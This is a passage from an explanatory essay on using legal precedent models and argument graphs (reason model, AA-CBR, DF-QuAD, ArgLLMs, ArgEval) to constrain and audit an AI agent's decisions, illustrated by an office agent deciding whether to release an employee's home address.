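- **r1 and w1.** Withholding because of w1 has a defeater, precedent 1, and no supporter, because last month's refusal relied on w2. Release is still forced.
- **r1 and w2.** Release has precedent 1 as a supporter and the refusal as a defeater. For withholding it is the other way round. The agent may decide either way.
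- **r1, r3 and w2.** Many colleagues already know this address. Precedent 1 defeats withholding, and the refusal cannot support it, because r3 was absent from that case. Release is forced.

Before the contradiction, 16 of the 49 situations were settled. The contradiction reopens only two of these, both with r1 as the only factor for release and w2 but not w3 against it. The other 14 keep their forced outcomes. Canavotto also proves that the rule never forces both outcomes in the same case and always permits at least one.

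The repair is also practical for large case bases. A direct check for new inconsistencies would compare every possible reason on one side with every possible reason on the other, and the number of pairs doubles with each factor added to the catalogue. Canavotto's method needs at most two comparisons for each precedent that went the same way as the new decision and one for each that went the other way. For a case base the size of CATO's, which has 148 cases, that is at most 296 comparisons.

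When both outcomes are permitted and each contradicts some precedent, Canavotto suggests preferring the decision with fewer defeaters, provided it has at least as many supporters. This doesn't help with r1 and w2, where each side has one defeater and one supporter. Applying the rule to an agent's unreviewed decisions also seems risky. An agent might decide the same question a thousand times in a week, which a court rarely does, and each repetition of a mistake would count as another supporter. The company should count only decisions that a reviewer has examined separately.

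Other models use information about who made each decision and when. In *When Precedents Clash* (2024), a case decided in ignorance of a binding precedent from a higher court is *per incuriam* ("through lack of care"), and later courts can discard it. If the company's privacy officer had issued precedent 1 as a ruling that binds individual reviewers, and last month's reviewer had overlooked it, the company could discard the refusal without weighing the two decisions. This works only if the company has recorded whose rulings bind whom.

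### Adding degrees and issues

The office example uses yes-or-no factors. Prakken shows how both models can work with degrees instead, using the tax-law question of whether a person who moved abroad for a while has changed their fiscal domicile. A longer stay and a larger share of income earned abroad both favour a change. Suppose a court ruled that one taxpayer's domicile had changed after she stayed abroad for 30 months and earned 60% of her income there. The next taxpayer stayed for 24 months and earned 75% there.

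In the result model, the second case is open because the stay was shorter. In Prakken's reason model, the court can state thresholds with its decision. If it said that 12 months would have been enough with 60% of income earned abroad, the second taxpayer's domicile has changed too, since he exceeds both figures. Stating thresholds could also work for absences from the office. When a reviewer approves the release of an address after five days without contact, it would be useful to record whether two days would have been enough.

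For this version, the company only has to say which side a higher value of each measure favours. It does not have to decide at what point an absence stops favouring privacy and starts favouring release, which Prakken argues is often hard to say. However, every measure in the case needs a threshold. Horty showed that his first attempt at a reason model with degrees was equivalent to the result model, and then revised his model.

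Bench-Capon and Atkinson prefer to keep factors yes-or-no, but this creates a problem if the catalogue has a weaker and a stronger factor for the same thing. Suppose the company adds the factor for direct evidence of an emergency and records it in place of r1. Precedent 1 then no longer applies, because its stated reason is missing, even though the case for release is stronger. Bench-Capon and Atkinson propose recording the weaker factor whenever the stronger one is present, and add that any explanation should still mention the factor that was actually there.

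Grouping factors by issue also changes how often the reason model forces an outcome. Bench-Capon and Atkinson illustrate this with six trade secret cases, all won by the plaintiff, in an order chosen for the illustration. The ordinary reason model forces the outcome in only one of the five cases after the first. Recording a separate reason for each contested issue raises that number to three.

*Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* is one of the two extra cases. The defendant argued that competitors could work out the information from the product, and that the plaintiff had disclosed it in negotiations. In one earlier case in the sequence, the court had rejected the first argument because the product was unique. In another, the court had rejected the second because the defendant knew the information was confidential. Both reasons also applied in *Mason*, but under the ordinary reason model neither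 precedent binds the court, because each involved only one of the two arguments. If the precedents are divided by issue, the court can apply each one to the argument it dealt with. In the actual judgment, the court cited three precedents on whether the information was a trade secret and did not discuss what else had been in dispute in them.

The same division would constrain the office agent more. Suppose an unverified requester reports an emergency, and many colleagues already know the address. On the whole-case approach, r3 distinguishes this case from precedent 2, so the agent may release the address. If the company divides the case by issue, r3 has no bearing on whether an unverified person may ask, so precedent 2 still requires the agent to withhold the address.

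Some precedents create this structure. Bench-Capon and Atkinson take the idea of a "framework precedent" from Adam Rigoni, whose example is *Lemon v. Kurtzman*, a 1971 US Supreme Court decision on public money for religious schools. Later courts used the case more for its three-part test than for how it weighed the facts. If a reviewer rules that an agent must always establish who is asking before it considers anything else, the reviewer has also set a framework precedent. The case base should record it separately, because a list of outranked factors can't express it.

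### Consistent and wrong

Two precedents can conflict only if they have opposite outcomes, so a record in which one side always wins is consistent however bad the decisions are. For example, an agent that releases every address it is asked for never contradicts itself. If the case base contains only the agent's own decisions, finding no contradictions may mean that the agent weighs the factors carefully or that it ignores those favoring one side. The auditor should check how many precedents favored each side before interpreting the number of contradictions.

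Finding no contradiction also leaves open how an agent would decide many other situations. Liu and colleagues prove that a case base is consistent exactly when at least one classifier agrees with all of it, covers every possible situation, and never reverses an outcome when the argument for that outcome gets stronger. There is usually more than one such classifier. In the office example, two agents could agree with both precedents and all 16 forced outcomes, yet decide the remaining 33 situations in opposite ways.

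Adding precedents set by people allows the agent's decisions to be checked against an independent standard, but that standard includes people's mistakes. If the catalogue has no factor for an employee's complaint that her manager followed her home, precedent 1 requires release even to that manager under the reason model. If the agent refuses in order to protect her, the check flags the refusal as the contradiction.

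## Building the case base and revising it after a challenge

A bad precedent can make a protective refusal count as a contradiction, so it matters who sets the precedents and who can change them. A company can take precedents from experts, the people its agent's decisions affect, decisions its staff made before it deployed the agent, or the agent's own past decisions.

### Whose decisions become precedents

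In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal for collecting such cases and began testing it on legal advice. They gathered 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks for a legal strategy. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate and which facts their judgment depended on. The kinds of answer ranged from a refusal to a detailed answer citing specific laws. For the game company, the relevant facts included whether children play the games and what data the company collects. GPT-4 then wrote variants of each question that differed in one such fact. In one variant the company's advertisers collect no data, in another they collect their own, and in a third they also share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate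 and how harmful each kind of answer would be, and correct variants that make no sense.

The experts therefore supply the factors and the public supplies the outcomes. But the raters don't give reasons, so their ratings would support only the result model. The variants partly make up for this, because if the preferred answer changes when one fact changes, that fact made the difference. Feng and colleagues did not test whether a model with such a repository gives better answers.

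*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, describes an older system called GenEth, in which experts named the ethically relevant features of a domain and also decided the dilemmas. Experts have knowledge and professional standing, but they may share blind spots, and the people affected usually have no say in choosing them.

Communities often have unwritten norms. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether a community's past decisions convey these norms better than its guidelines do. Their program retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to that of a new case. A person or a language model marks which ones apply as precedents, and those precedents determine the outcome.

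Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 people from two groups with different experiences of online abuse rated how toxic posts were. In four of the five groups, people using precedents matched the group's existing verdicts 16 to 23 percentage points more often than people using guidelines. For language models, the improvement was 21 to 33 points in the same four groups. In the fifth, the forum AmItheAsshole, precedents made no significant difference. Chen and Zhang suspect this is because its moderators tend to be lenient in ambiguous cases.

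In the four groups that gained, the precedents helped only when they were binding. After reviewing the retrieved cases, participants also gave their own final verdicts, which were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. An auditor should therefore not assume that a decision follows the similar cases listed next to it.

The precedents had an advantage over the guidelines because they came from the same collection of verdicts as the test cases. Accuracy here means agreement with what the group had already decided, so if a community's past verdicts were unfair to some of its members, the method would reproduce the unfairness.

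The personnel department probably answered many requests for addresses before the agent took over. Those decisions have some authority because accountable people made them in response to real requests. But the staff were not trying to set precedents. They may not have recorded their reasons, or may have been more generous to colleagues they knew.

The agent's own record is the easiest source of cases to collect, but it has the least authority. *When Precedents Clash* models the English courts, where County Court decisions do not bind later courts. Each of the agent's decisions could have the same status until a reviewer examines it and adopts it as a precedent.

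### Adding norms one decision at a time

Whoever sets the precedents doesn't have to settle everything in advance. In 2022 Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty proposed using the reason model outside the law, giving as examples a child-care robot and the choice of who receives a donor organ. *Towards a generalized Reason Model* (Thölke, 2024) summarises the design as a program that gathers decided cases, either by observing people or by extracting facts from documents, and a separate reasoner that works out what those cases require in a new situation.

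A case base is meant to avoid two problems: people who write norms by hand have to foresee every complication, and people who train a model on examples can't easily tell which norms it has learned. Each entry is a single decision that a person can read and dispute. Norms built this way grow piecemeal, like the common law in Horty's account. They are also "distributed", as Canavotto put it in a talk that Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues record in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, so different people can contribute decisions. In the office example, one reviewer could rank safety above privacy in precedent 1, and another could deal with unverified accounts in precedent 2.

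The people who contribute decisions may disagree. Thölke points out that parents from several families are very unlikely to agree on every situation a child-care robot might face, and two offices of one company might also disagree. Thölke also considers two outcomes too few for general use, because they don't show whether one side won narrowly or clearly. The office agent often has a third option, such as asking the personnel department for a welfare check. The company could treat whether to use that option as a separate question with its own precedents.

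Alcaraz and colleagues also learn from decided cases, but they use them to estimate a numerical weight for each reason. They do this with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. In a new case, the side with the greater total weight wins, which settles cases that precedents would leave open. But a weight is harder to challenge than a precedent, because it is derived from all the cases together rather than from one decision that somebody made for a reason.

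### Principles, rules and cases

A company with written principles might ask why it also needs cases. Legal theorists have long debated how the two are related. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) discusses H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but less clearly bicycles or an ambulance, and any definition the council adds will contain words that also need defining. On Hart's account, decided cases gradually settle these uncertainties. Cass Sunstein gives cases a larger role. He argues that people who disagree about principles can often agree on an outcome, which he calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", and that later decisions can proceed from that outcome by analogy.

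Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* pairs Sunstein with case-based methods like that of Feng and colleagues, and Ronald Dworkin with Constitutional AI. Dworkin thought judges should interpret the law in light of principles that justify it, and in Constitutional AI a model learns from critiques that apply written principles to its answers. Dworkin's work also shows a limit of relying on cases alone, because several different rulings may fit the same precedents. In the office example, reviewers need something other than precedent to decide the 33 situations that precedents 1 and 2 leave open.

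Sunstein's approach also has a drawback, because leaving room for different principles makes a precedent less useful for constraining the agent. Suppose two reviewers agree that the safety officer should get the address in precedent 1, but one thinks that danger to someone's life outweighs privacy and the other thinks that checking on staff is the officer's job. They could record the outcome and leave the reason blank, but precedent 1 would then settle only half as many situations as it does with safety (r1) as its stated reason.

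Some researchers have tried to reduce the discretion that written principles leave to their interpreters. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) turned principles from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude into 56 rules, then asked five open-weight models whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations.

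Courts reduce such disagreement with canons of construction, which are conventions for interpreting statutes, and legislatures can amend unclear statutes. He and colleagues tried an equivalent of each. They first took the five rules with the most disagreement and had all the models interpret them using the same strategy, such as reading the rule narrowly. They tested 12 strategies this way. This generally reduced disagreement, although for some rules only a few strategies helped.

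In the second experiment, a language model rewrote five ambiguous rules, and another judged 5,000 conversations using each of the 12 strategies. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all the strategies lead to the same verdict and 1 if the verdicts split evenly. One rule required replies to "respect" everyone's privacy, reputation and property, among other things. Changing "respect" to "not infringe upon" reduced the average entropy from 0.345 to 0.096.

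Some of this improvement probably comes from the revised rules requiring less. Another original rule required replies to discourage and oppose torture and slavery. The revised rule only forbids promoting or condoning them, which nearly any ordinary reply satisfies. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that a more consistent rule may still not match what its author intended.

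A clearer privacy rule would help the office agent but probably wouldn't resolve whether two days of silence justify giving out an address. A precedent can resolve that question and affects only the situations it covers, while amending the rule can affect every request.

### What a challenge changes

Suppose the case base contains only precedents 1 and 2. In the silent colleague's case (r1 and w1), precedent 1 forces release, so the agent gives the colleague's address to the team leader. The colleague turns out to be well and complains. She could challenge the decision in four ways.

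She might dispute factor r1 by saying that she had been silent for only one day, which was marked as leave in her calendar, so nobody had reason to fear for her safety. If the reviewer agrees, r1 is removed from the record and no factor favours release. The two precedents still settle the same situations, but the ruling narrows when r1 applies, so fewer future requests will count as safety cases.

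Correcting a factor in an old precedent needs more care. Suppose the company discovers that the safety officer in precedent 1 had used an unverified account. If it only adds w3 (unverified) to the record, precedent 1 will rank safety above verification and contradict precedent 2. The corrected precedent alone would also force release in all 28 situations that contain r1. The reviewer should instead decide the corrected case again.

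She might accept the facts but dispute the stated reason, arguing that safety alone was not enough in precedent 1 and that the officer's job (r2) mattered too. If the company amends the reason to r1 and r2 together, her own case becomes open. A reviewer who then decides it in her favour because of w1 creates a new precedent for withholding. Amending the reason in this way is a restrictive reinterpretation, which Mullins treats as a limited form of overruling, so the company should require the same authority for it as for overruling.

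**Distinguish.** She might point out that she had complained about this team leader following her home. The company then adds the missing factor, w4, for subjects who want protection from the requester, and rules that it outweighs r1. Precedent 1 stands and still forces release in the same 12 situations. However, reviewers must now reread the original requests behind both precedents, because nobody looked for w4 when the company recorded them.

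Finally, she might ask the company to **overrule** precedent 1, arguing that it was wrong and that concern for someone's safety should not be enough to justify disclosing a home address. If the company agrees, it removes precedent 1 and rules in her case that w1 outweighs r1.

The table includes the effect of the ruling in her favour:

| Challenge | Change | Situations forced to release | Situations forced to withhold |
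|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12 of 49 | 4 of 49 |
| Dispute a factor | Fewer requests count as r1 | 12 of 49 | 4 of 49 |
| Dispute the stated reason | Precedent 1 requires r1 and r2 | 6 of 49 | 6 of 49 |
| Distinguish | New factor w4 outweighs r1 | 12 of 105 | 12 of 105 |
| Overrule | Company removes precedent 1 | 0 of 49 | 6 of 49 |

The total rises to 105 because a fourth factor for withholding allows 56 new combinations.

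If the colleague only wants the company to admit that it wrongly disclosed her address, disputing a factor may be enough. If she thinks the agent shouldn't disclose anyone's address for this reason, she has to ask the company to remove precedent 1. The company would then need to review the other addresses the agent released under it, which it can find easily only if its log names the precedent behind each decision. Chen and Zhang argue that recording the precedents behind a judgment makes the judgment easier to audit.

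### Precedents that clash

The company also has to decide who may overrule whom. In *When Precedents Clash*, a higher court can always overrule a lower one, but never the reverse, even if the lower court expects the higher one to change its mind. A court can overrule itself only under certain conditions. The UK Supreme Court, for instance, usually sits in a larger panel when it does so. The company could similarly let its privacy officer overrule any reviewer but require a second signature before the officer departs from one of their own earlier rulings.

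Precedents can still conflict even when none has been explicitly overruled. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example from trade secret law. One plaintiff won even though she had disclosed the secret to outsiders, and another lost even though the defendant had used deception. In both cases the plaintiff had taken security measures, and others could have worked out the secret from the product. If a third case combines all these facts, the first precedent requires a win for the plaintiff and the second a win for the defendant.

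Comparing the facts can't resolve this, so *When Precedents Clash* follows the latest decision of the highest court, as courts in the United States do. It gives later decisions priority because political, economic or social changes may affect how a court views a precedent.

In the office, precedent 1 clashes with last month's refusal. If the privacy officer issued precedent 1, the officer's higher rank settles the matter.

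If reviewers of equal rank made both rulings, the result depends on whether reviewers must follow one another's decisions. If they don't have to, the refusal overrules precedent 1 because it came later. Precedent 1 then loses its force in every situation, even those where nobody asked for privacy. Only six situations remain settled, all in favour of withholding. Canavotto's repair for inconsistent case bases kept 14 settled.

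If reviewers must follow one another, last month's reviewer had no power to depart from precedent 1, and the refusal was *per incuriam* (decided in ignorance of binding authority). Other reviewers can disregard it and release the address. But under the definitions in *When Precedents Clash*, a lower court has to follow a higher court's decision even if it was *per incuriam*. An agent ranked below the reviewers would therefore have to follow the refusal and withhold the address, although a reviewer handling the same request would release it. The agent should refer such clashes to a reviewer.

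The rule also fails when two conflicting decisions have the same rank and date. *When Precedents Clash* allows decisions from the same day or week to count as simultaneous, because the courts may not have had a chance to read each other's reasons. Such ties could be common in a company where several reviewers check an agent's decisions every day.

### Early mistakes and early majorities

A common objection to precedent is that it entrenches early mistakes and the views of whoever decided first. In the office example, reversing the order of two decisions changes what the agent must do later. Suppose last month's refusal had come before precedent 1. The refusal ranks w2 above r1, so the reviewer of precedent 1 would have needed a reason besides safety to release the address to the safety officer. The silent colleague's case would then have been open, so the agent would not have had to give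 out her address.

The first reviewers may also not represent the people their rulings later affect. Chen and Zhang note that a community's norms change as new members join. Caputo criticises efforts to choose principles for AI by majority vote because they can override substantial minorities. A panel that decides the first cases by majority could do the same, and its precedents would continue to bind people who had no vote.

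A bad precedent may survive even though later reviewers can distinguish or overrule it. The next case may not differ from it in any relevant way, and reviewers may never consider overruling it unless someone complains. A colleague whose address the agent gave out, for example, might not know about it.

Another reply is that the alternatives also entrench somebody's views. Caputo observes that the principles given to models come either from small groups in AI laboratories or from the majority of those asked. A model may also have learned preferences in training that nobody has written down, and these are harder to find and challenge than a precedent with a date, an author and a stated reason. This is a good argument for recording precedents, but it does not justify following a bad one.

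Sunstein's preference for agreement on particular cases suggests making early rulings narrow. If the reason for precedent 1 had been both r1 and r2 from the start, an error in it would have done less damage. The company would have to refer more requests to reviewers at first, when the reviewers have the least experience, but each ruling would commit the company to less.

The company could also treat its first precedents as provisional and regularly have new reviewers decide some of those cases without seeing the original outcome. If most of these reviewers would have refused the request in precedent 1, the company should consider overruling that precedent even if nobody has complained.

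## Weighing arguments in an explicit graph

An agent also has to answer requests that the case base leaves open. In the office example, Precedents 1 and 2 settle only 16 of the 49 possible situations. For the rest, the company could write out the considerations on each side as arguments and use a fixed rule to work out which side wins. Researchers call a set of arguments, with the attacks and supports between them, an argument graph.

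### Attacks and defences

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a very simple kind of argument graph, with attacks but no supports. Suppose a team leader asks for the address of a colleague who has gone silent, and there are three arguments:

- **A:** Release the address, because she may be in danger.
- **B:** Withhold it, because she asked the company to keep it private.
- **C:** She withdrew that request last week.

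A and B attack each other, since the agent can't act on both, and C attacks B. The agent first accepts the arguments that have no attackers, here only C. It then adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, meaning that they attack all of its attackers. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so the agent accepts A as well. It repeats this step until there is nothing left to add. The accepted arguments, here A and C, form the grounded extension, and the agent releases the address.

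Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, but it can be empty. Without C, both A and B have an attacker, so the agent has no unattacked argument to start from. It could consistently accept either one alone, but the graph contains no reason to prefer A to B. Value tradeoffs often have this structure, because people can agree that each side has a point and still disagree about which point matters more.

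### When an attack fails

In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon labels each argument with the value it serves. An attack fails if the attacked argument serves a higher-ranked value than the attacker. Researchers call a ranking of values an "audience" (*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, 2019). If the audience ranks safety above privacy, B's attack on A fails, so the agent releases the address. Under the opposite ranking, A's attack on B fails and the agent withholds it.

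Bench-Capon makes an exception for factual arguments, which defeat any argument they attack, whatever the ranking. If C is put back in the graph, even the audience that ranks privacy first has to accept the release, because the colleague no longer objects to it.

With more arguments, the ranking can matter less than people expect. Bench-Capon illustrates this with a dispute from moral philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, and uses some of hers. The dispute is over whether he owes her anything.

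| | Argument | Value | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Hal may use another person's property to save his life | Life | b, e |
| b | Hal must compensate Carla | Property | c |
| c | Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay | Life | d, f |
| d | Even starvation does not excuse theft | Property | a |
| e | Hal is endangering Carla's life | Life | b |
| f | Nobody may save their own life by endangering another's | Life | a |

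An audience that ranks property first accepts b because c's attack on it fails, so Hal must compensate Carla. An audience that ranks life first reaches the same conclusion. For them, b's attack on e fails, so e stands and defeats a. Without a, f stands and defeats c, the only attacker of b. Bench-Capon calls b "objectively acceptable" because it survives under every ranking.

Now suppose Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself, which removes e. The audience that ranks life first accepts a and c, and Hal owes nothing. The audience that ranks property first still requires him to pay. A single fact about Carla determines whether the two audiences disagree. An auditor can run a graph under every ranking to see whether a dispute about an agent's decision is about values. If all the rankings lead to the same decision, critics would do better to challenge the arguments than the ranking.

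A ranking of values can't settle a conflict in which both sides appeal to the same value. If the colleague once complained that this team leader followed her home, her safety is both a reason to release the address and a reason to withhold it. Bench-Capon describes such a conflict as a dilemma in which people must choose without rational grounds. Most people would say they do have grounds, because one danger is greater or more likely than the other, but a ranking of values doesn't represent how large or likely a danger is.

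### Precedents as arguments

Precedents can also serve as the arguments in a graph. Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Francesca Toni introduced this method in 2016 as AA-CBR (abstract argumentation and case-based reasoning). Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021) use an example from criminal law to explain it, in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*.

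The graph starts with a default argument for the outcome when the court knows nothing about the case, here "not guilty". Each past case is an argument for its own outcome. It attacks a case with the opposite outcome if it contains all of that case's facts and more, unless there is a third case with the attacker's outcome whose set of facts lies between theirs. The new case attacks every precedent containing a fact that the new case lacks, because such a precedent is irrelevant. The program returns the default outcome if the default argument is in the grounded extension, and the opposite outcome otherwise.

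Suppose a court has convicted one defendant of homicide. A second defendant also killed someone, but in self-defence. The program predicts a conviction, because the first case attacks the default and no case attacks that one. If the court acquits the second defendant, the acquittal joins the graph and attacks the earlier conviction. From then on, the program predicts an acquittal for anyone who killed in self-defence and did nothing else.

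AA-CBR does not represent which side a fact favours. To apply it to trade secret cases, Paulino-Passos and Toni turned each precedent into several arguments. Each argument contains all the factors favouring the winning side and a different selection of those favouring the losing side. Precedent 1 becomes four arguments for release, all with r1 (safety) and r2 (the requester's job needs the address). Precedent 2 becomes two arguments for withholding, both with w1 (sensitive), w2 (the colleague asked for privacy) and w3 (unverified requester).

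In the silent colleague's case, which contains only r1 and w1, all six arguments are irrelevant because r2 and w3 are missing. The program therefore returns the company's chosen default. The result model leaves this case open, and the reason model forces release. If the default is to withhold the address, AA-CBR's answer contradicts the stated reason in precedent 1.

A cautious default can lead to a less cautious decision. Suppose a request contains r1, r2 and all three factors for withholding. Both precedents are relevant, and neither attacks the other. If the default is to withhold, precedent 1 attacks it successfully and the program releases the address to an unverified requester. If the default is to release, precedent 2 attacks it successfully and the program withholds the address.

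The order of decisions can also change the program's predictions. Suppose courts have convicted people of homicide and of defamation, but acquitted one defendant who killed in self-defence and another whose damaging allegation was true. If a new defendant faces both charges and has both excuses, the program predicts an acquittal. But suppose a court first convicts someone else, who killed in self-defence and defamed a person without excuse. Although the program had predicted this conviction, adding it to the graph creates an attack on the self-defence acquittal, and the program now predicts that the defendant with both excuses is guilty.

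Paulino-Passos and Toni found the same effect with 32 American trade secret cases. A lawyer with two cases to argue could win one for the plaintiff just by having the other decided first. They solve this by adding a case only if the existing graph would predict its outcome incorrectly. The office has a similar problem if its agent adds its own routine decisions to the case base, because even decisions that merely follow precedent could change later ones.

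### Adding up strengths

The graphs so far treat an argument as either accepted or not. To represent stronger and weaker arguments, researchers give each one a base score between 0 and 1 and let arguments support as well as attack one another. A rule then calculates the strength of the argument at the root of the graph, here "release the address". One such rule is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate, which Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, define as follows:

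1. **Combine each side.** Subtract each argument's strength from 1, multiply the results, and subtract the product from 1. A side with no arguments gets 0.
2. **Move the root's score.** If the supporters are stronger, the root's score rises by the gap between the two sides times its distance from 1. If the attackers are stronger, it falls by the gap times its distance from 0. If the sides are equal, it stays the same.

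Suppose the root starts at 0.5, and the agent releases the address if the final score is above 0.5. The only supporter is r1, at 0.8. The attackers, w1 at 0.5 and w2 at 0.4, combine to 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. Support exceeds attack by 0.1, so the root rises to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55 and the agent releases the address. The next two rows of the table show what happens when the requester turns out to be unverified, and when a reviewer then decides that r1 deserves a higher score.

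| Arguments | For | Against | Root | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 at 0.8; w1 at 0.5, w2 at 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.55 | Release |
| The same, with w3 added at 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.475 | Withhold |
| The same, with r1 raised to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.525 | Release |

Unlike a ranking of values, this rule lets several weaker arguments outweigh a strong one. That often seems right, but it makes the result depend on how someone divides up the arguments. Suppose the requester is verified, so w3 does not apply, but the graph contains w1 twice in different words, once as "home addresses are sensitive" and once as "people expect their address to stay confidential". The attackers then combine to 0.85, the same as if the requester were unverified, and the agent withholds the address.

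In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) reject adding up objections across people. They follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is permissible if it fits principles that nobody affected could reasonably reject. Each objection must come from one person on their own behalf, so the number of objections is irrelevant.

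In their example, a household assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it is talking to the smoker's partner. The smoker gives privacy a weight of 3, and the partner gives autonomy a weight of 2, because knowing would allow better-informed choices. A reason needs a weight of at least 2 to count. Only the person the information is about can object on privacy grounds, and only the person who would receive it can appeal to autonomy. The assistant keeps the secret because privacy has the greater weight.

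If the company used this approach, r1, at 0.8, would separately defeat each of the three arguments for withholding the address, and the agent would release it even to the unverified requester. Repeating an argument would no longer help, but people could win by overstating how much they care, as Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also assumes that a 3 from one person means the same as a 3 from another.

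### Letting a language model write the graph

So far a person has supplied the arguments and scores. In Freedman and colleagues' system, argumentative LLMs (ArgLLMs), a language model supplies both. Given a claim, the model writes arguments for and against it, and sometimes further arguments about those. It then scores each argument, and DF-QuAD calculates whether the claim is true. The system was about as accurate as asking the model directly.

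One of their examples is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The model answered "false" both when asked directly and when it reasoned step by step. As part of an ArgLLM, it wrote a supporting argument that the works had been controversial and scored it at 0.85. It scored the opposing argument, which began by noting the lack of precise historical records, at 0.70. The rule then returned "true". The graph shows how the system reached this answer, but it can't show why the same model had answered "false" twice.

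The scores matter a great deal but have little justification. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) compared asking a model for a number with three other ways of estimating its confidence in its arguments. According to a later paper by members of the same research group, asking for a number worked best. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the dependence on one model by having three models write arguments and a fourth score them. It can also merge arguments with similar meanings, which should reduce repetition.

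### One-off and lasting corrections

People can correct a graph by changing a score or adding an argument. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web page where users move a slider to change the confidence in an argument, or press a button to add a supporting or attacking argument. The system then recalculates its answer. It generates at most two layers of arguments below the claim, to avoid overloading users. The correction applies only to the case at hand. If another team leader makes the same request tomorrow, the model writes and scores new arguments, and may repeat the mistake.

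A correction lasts only if the system reuses the corrected graph. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, March 2026) presents ArgEval, which builds reusable graphs from policy documents. A language model lists the options that the documents mention and writes one general graph for each, in which every argument has a score and a condition for when it applies. For a new case, the model only extracts the relevant facts. The program then removes the arguments whose conditions the case does not meet and scores the rest with DF-QuAD. In the office example, the graph for releasing an address might contain r1 with the condition that nobody has heard from the colleague for two days.

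Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They gave it four clinical guidelines, kept nine treatments, and created 360 short patient descriptions by combining ages, tumour locations and other characteristics. For each patient, an algorithm labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, which gave 3,240 labels. An oncologist had informed and reviewed the algorithm's rules. A system's score matched a label if it fell within a broad range, such as 0.5 to 1 for "recommended". The table shows the share of matches for two models, with the lowest and highest results where there were several versions.

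| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| ArgLLMs, adapted to several options | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% |
| ArgEval | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% |

The best version of ArgEval did slightly better than either model alone, but the range of results was very wide. Versions in which the model also scored the root did particularly badly. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment can deserve a high score in general and still be wrong for a particular patient. A flaw in a general graph affects every patient, so reusing graphs spreads mistakes as well as corrections. The main practical advantage was that ArgEval generated less than half as much text as the model did when asked directly.

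They then tried correcting a version that matched 80.1% of the labels. For one elderly patient, it had ranked both high-dose radiotherapy and surgery above a more suitable drug. The radiotherapy graph already contained arguments that a lower dose suits elderly patients, but the arguments for the high dose outweighed them. The researchers slightly raised the scores of the arguments for a lower dose and lowered those of the arguments for the high dose. The surgery graph also contained the right objections, but the model had not recognised that they apply to a tumour in the thalamus, so the researchers only clarified the descriptions of two facts that the model had to extract.

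These changes, all prompted by one patient, raised the share of matches from 80.1% to 87.8% (about 250 labels). This is good evidence that a correction can carry over, though the test was favourable. The researchers picked a version with room for improvement, and a third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus, whereas real requests vary more. The researchers also knew which answers were right. A reviewer in an office may be mistaken, and a mistaken correction would carry over just as well.

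The office example shows how easily this could happen. The unverified request in the second row of the earlier table has exactly the same factors as precedent 2, where the agent withheld the address. The reviewer who raises r1 to 0.9 reverses that outcome. This affects only one colleague if it is a one-off correction, but in a general graph it would apply to every request that mentions someone's safety, and the company would have overruled precedent 2 without discussing it.

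The reviewer could also have got the same answer by lowering w3 from 0.5 to 0.3, which brings the root to 0.505. That would affect every request from an unverified account instead. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) provides an algorithm that adjusts the weights of attacks and supports until the graph produces a desired result. It worked well in tests on artificial graphs. In an audit, it could help a reviewer find a small correction, but it could equally help someone justify a decision they had already made. The company should therefore ask for a reason for every change in a general graph, and check the change against its precedents before adopting it.

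### What "faithful by construction" covers

Dejl and colleagues describe the explanations that ArgEval and similar systems produce as faithful by construction. This is true of the calculation. Anyone can apply DF-QuAD to the scores in the office example and get 0.55, and removing w2 shows exactly how much it affected the result. A reasoning trace has no such guarantee, because the model's answer need not follow from the text it writes.

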